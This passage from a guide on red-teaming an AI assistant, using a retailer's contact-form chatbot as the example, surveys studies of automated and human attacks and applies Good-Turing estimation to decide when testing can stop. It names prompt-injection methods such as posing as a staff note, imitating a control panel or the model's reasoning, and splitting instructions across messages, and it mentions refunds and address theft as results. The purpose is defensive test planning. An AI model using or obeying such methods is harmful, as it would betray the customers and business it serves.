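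In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), rewarding an attacker for variety slightly lowered its success on the kinds of task it had trained on and raised its success on other kinds. With some settings, training collapsed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded.

A tool's results may also differ from its purpose. *OpenRT* (2026) gave Rainbow Teaming a diversity score below 0.001 because its prompts for different requests were almost identical, while another tool scored 0.820. Rainbow Teaming was designed for variety, so the low score is surprising and may reflect how OpenRT set it up. In the same tests, one tool with little variety succeeded 97.5% of the time on GPT-5.2, so variety and success don't always go together. The retailer's team should therefore read a sample of a tool's successful attacks before trusting the tool's description.

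### People and automated tools

People and automated tools seem to miss different things, though the comparisons mostly count successes. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 hacking challenges in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. People who used automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for people who worked by hand. More than half the automated cases also included manual work, and these hybrids did worse than pure automation (63.1% against 76.9%). People may have combined the two on harder challenges, so this doesn't show that manual work lowers the success rate. People who can write attack software are probably more skilled to begin with. Manual solutions came faster on some challenges that called for creative reasoning.

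*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared people in an attack competition with an automated search on a selected set of scenarios and defences. The people collectively succeeded in every case, and the search succeeded in 69%. But the competition had more than 500 participants, and a retailer might have two testers. Attacking models have also improved since October 2025.

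*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that automated attacks can find strange-looking inputs that people often miss. These attacks need access to the model's internals, so they matter less to the retailer. The paper also reports that the most capable attacking models perform as well as experienced human testers.

None of these comparisons shows whether people or tools find more distinct methods per hour. People may do well at this because they tend to get bored with a trick that works. In the interviews that NVIDIA summarises, testers were looking for something new, and they changed their approach when they sensed that the model was about to refuse. It makes sense to have a person find a method and a tool measure how widely it works, then have the person look for a different method.

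### Counting distinct findings

The team needs consistent labels to count methods. Attack names from research papers are a poor starting point, since Iyer and colleagues found one attack under 29 names. The study that NVIDIA summarises lists 35 techniques under 12 strategies, which range from changing the surface form of words to setting a request in a fictional world. Two testers could each use this list to label the same 20 successful attacks, then discuss the ones they labelled differently.

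When the team can't tell whether two attacks use the same method, it can remove the element it thinks they share and run both again. Ye and colleagues did this when they removed an attack's imitation of the model's reasoning but kept its argument. If the retailer's testers remove the claim that a staff member sent the messages, and both messages stop working, they probably rely on the same method.

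A count of fixes is often more useful to the retailer than a count of methods. Five methods may all end with the chat window loading an image, and one change to the window would stop all five thefts. One method might lead to both refunds and stolen addresses, which need separate limits in code. The report should give the number of attempts, successes, methods and separate fixes, because any one of these numbers alone can mislead.

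### Estimating the chance of a new method

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count species. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably others that nobody has seen. *STADS* (2018) applied the idea to software testing, with Good–Turing estimation, which Alan Turing is said to have developed while breaking Enigma codes. For attack methods, the estimate is:

chance that the next success uses an unseen method ≈ methods seen exactly once ÷ total successes

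Here are invented results for 20 successful attacks through the retailer's contact form:

| Method | Successes |
|---|---|
| Poses as a note from staff | 9 |
| Claims the customer's question is already answered | 5 |
| Imitates a control panel | 3 |
| Spreads instructions over several messages | 1 |
| Imitates the model's reasoning | 1 |
| Looks like an item on the assistant's to-do list | 1 |

Three methods appear only once, so the estimate is 3/20, or 15%. The successes that used them are the only three of the 20 whose method doesn't appear among the other 19, so a success compared with the rest would have looked new 15% of the time.

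Let pᵢ be the share of all possible successes that use method i. The chance that none of n independent successes uses method i is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected chance that the next success uses a new method is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all methods. The expected value of the estimate is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is slightly larger. On average the estimate is therefore a little too high, which is safer for a tester than too low.

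The estimate is an upper bound only on average, and with a small sample it can fall below the true value. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) simulated samples of 25 bug reports, drawn from 20 equally common software bugs. The estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was below the true value in 47% of the samples. In the retailer's example, one more or one fewer method seen exactly once would change the estimate by five percentage points.

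The team can also estimate how many more attempts it will need to find another method. If the 20 successes took 200 attempts, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new method is about 3/200, so finding one should take about 67 more attempts. If only one method has appeared exactly once after 400 attempts, the expected number rises to 400. The team can compare that with what it could find in another category in the same time.

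### When the estimate fails

The estimate assumes that successes are independent draws from the same source. A tool that repeats itself breaks this assumption. If it adds 480 rewordings of the staff note to the retailer's 20 successes, the estimate falls from 15% to 3/500, or 0.6%, although nobody has tried a new method. The low figure may be the correct chance that the tool's next success will use a new method, but it doesn't show that the contact form has few weaknesses.

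Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas similarly distinguish bugs found by users from bugs found by a program that generates test inputs. User reports can show how often other users will meet a new bug, while the program's results depend on how it chooses inputs. Attackers fit neither case well, because an attacker whose staff note fails will deliberately try something else.

Testers who change approach make the estimate too high. A tester who moves on after every success might find six methods in six successes, and the estimate would be 100% even if no other method worked. A low estimate can also stop being useful when a tester with different ideas joins the team.

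The estimate also depends on how the team labels attack methods. Counting a note from the warehouse and a note from the support desk as separate methods, for example, may add methods seen only once and raise the estimate. The team should settle the labels before looking at the estimate.

### When to stop

A stopping rule has to allow for these failures. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), on a different use of the estimate, warns that a rule based on it alone may stop too early when the sample is small. The retailer's team could use a rule like this one, whose thresholds are judgement calls:

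1. Restart the tool from scratch for each run and count only the first success of each run. This makes the successes more independent.
2. After at least 30 successes, calculate the estimate. If it is above 5%, continue with the same approach.
3. If it is 5% or lower, switch to a different approach, such as another tool or a person who hasn't seen the earlier results.
4. If the new approach produces 30 successes without a new method, stop. If it finds one, add it to the list and start the 30 again.

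By the 3/n rule, after 30 successes without a new method, the chance that the next success uses a new one could still be as high as about 10%. A team that lacks the resources to reach 60 successes can use smaller numbers and state them in its report. With few or no successes, the estimate is useless, and the team should instead use the minimum number of attempts it set for the category.

The team should start a new count after any fix, because the fix changes which attacks succeed. The testers also had little reason to try subtler attacks while a simple staff note worked every time.
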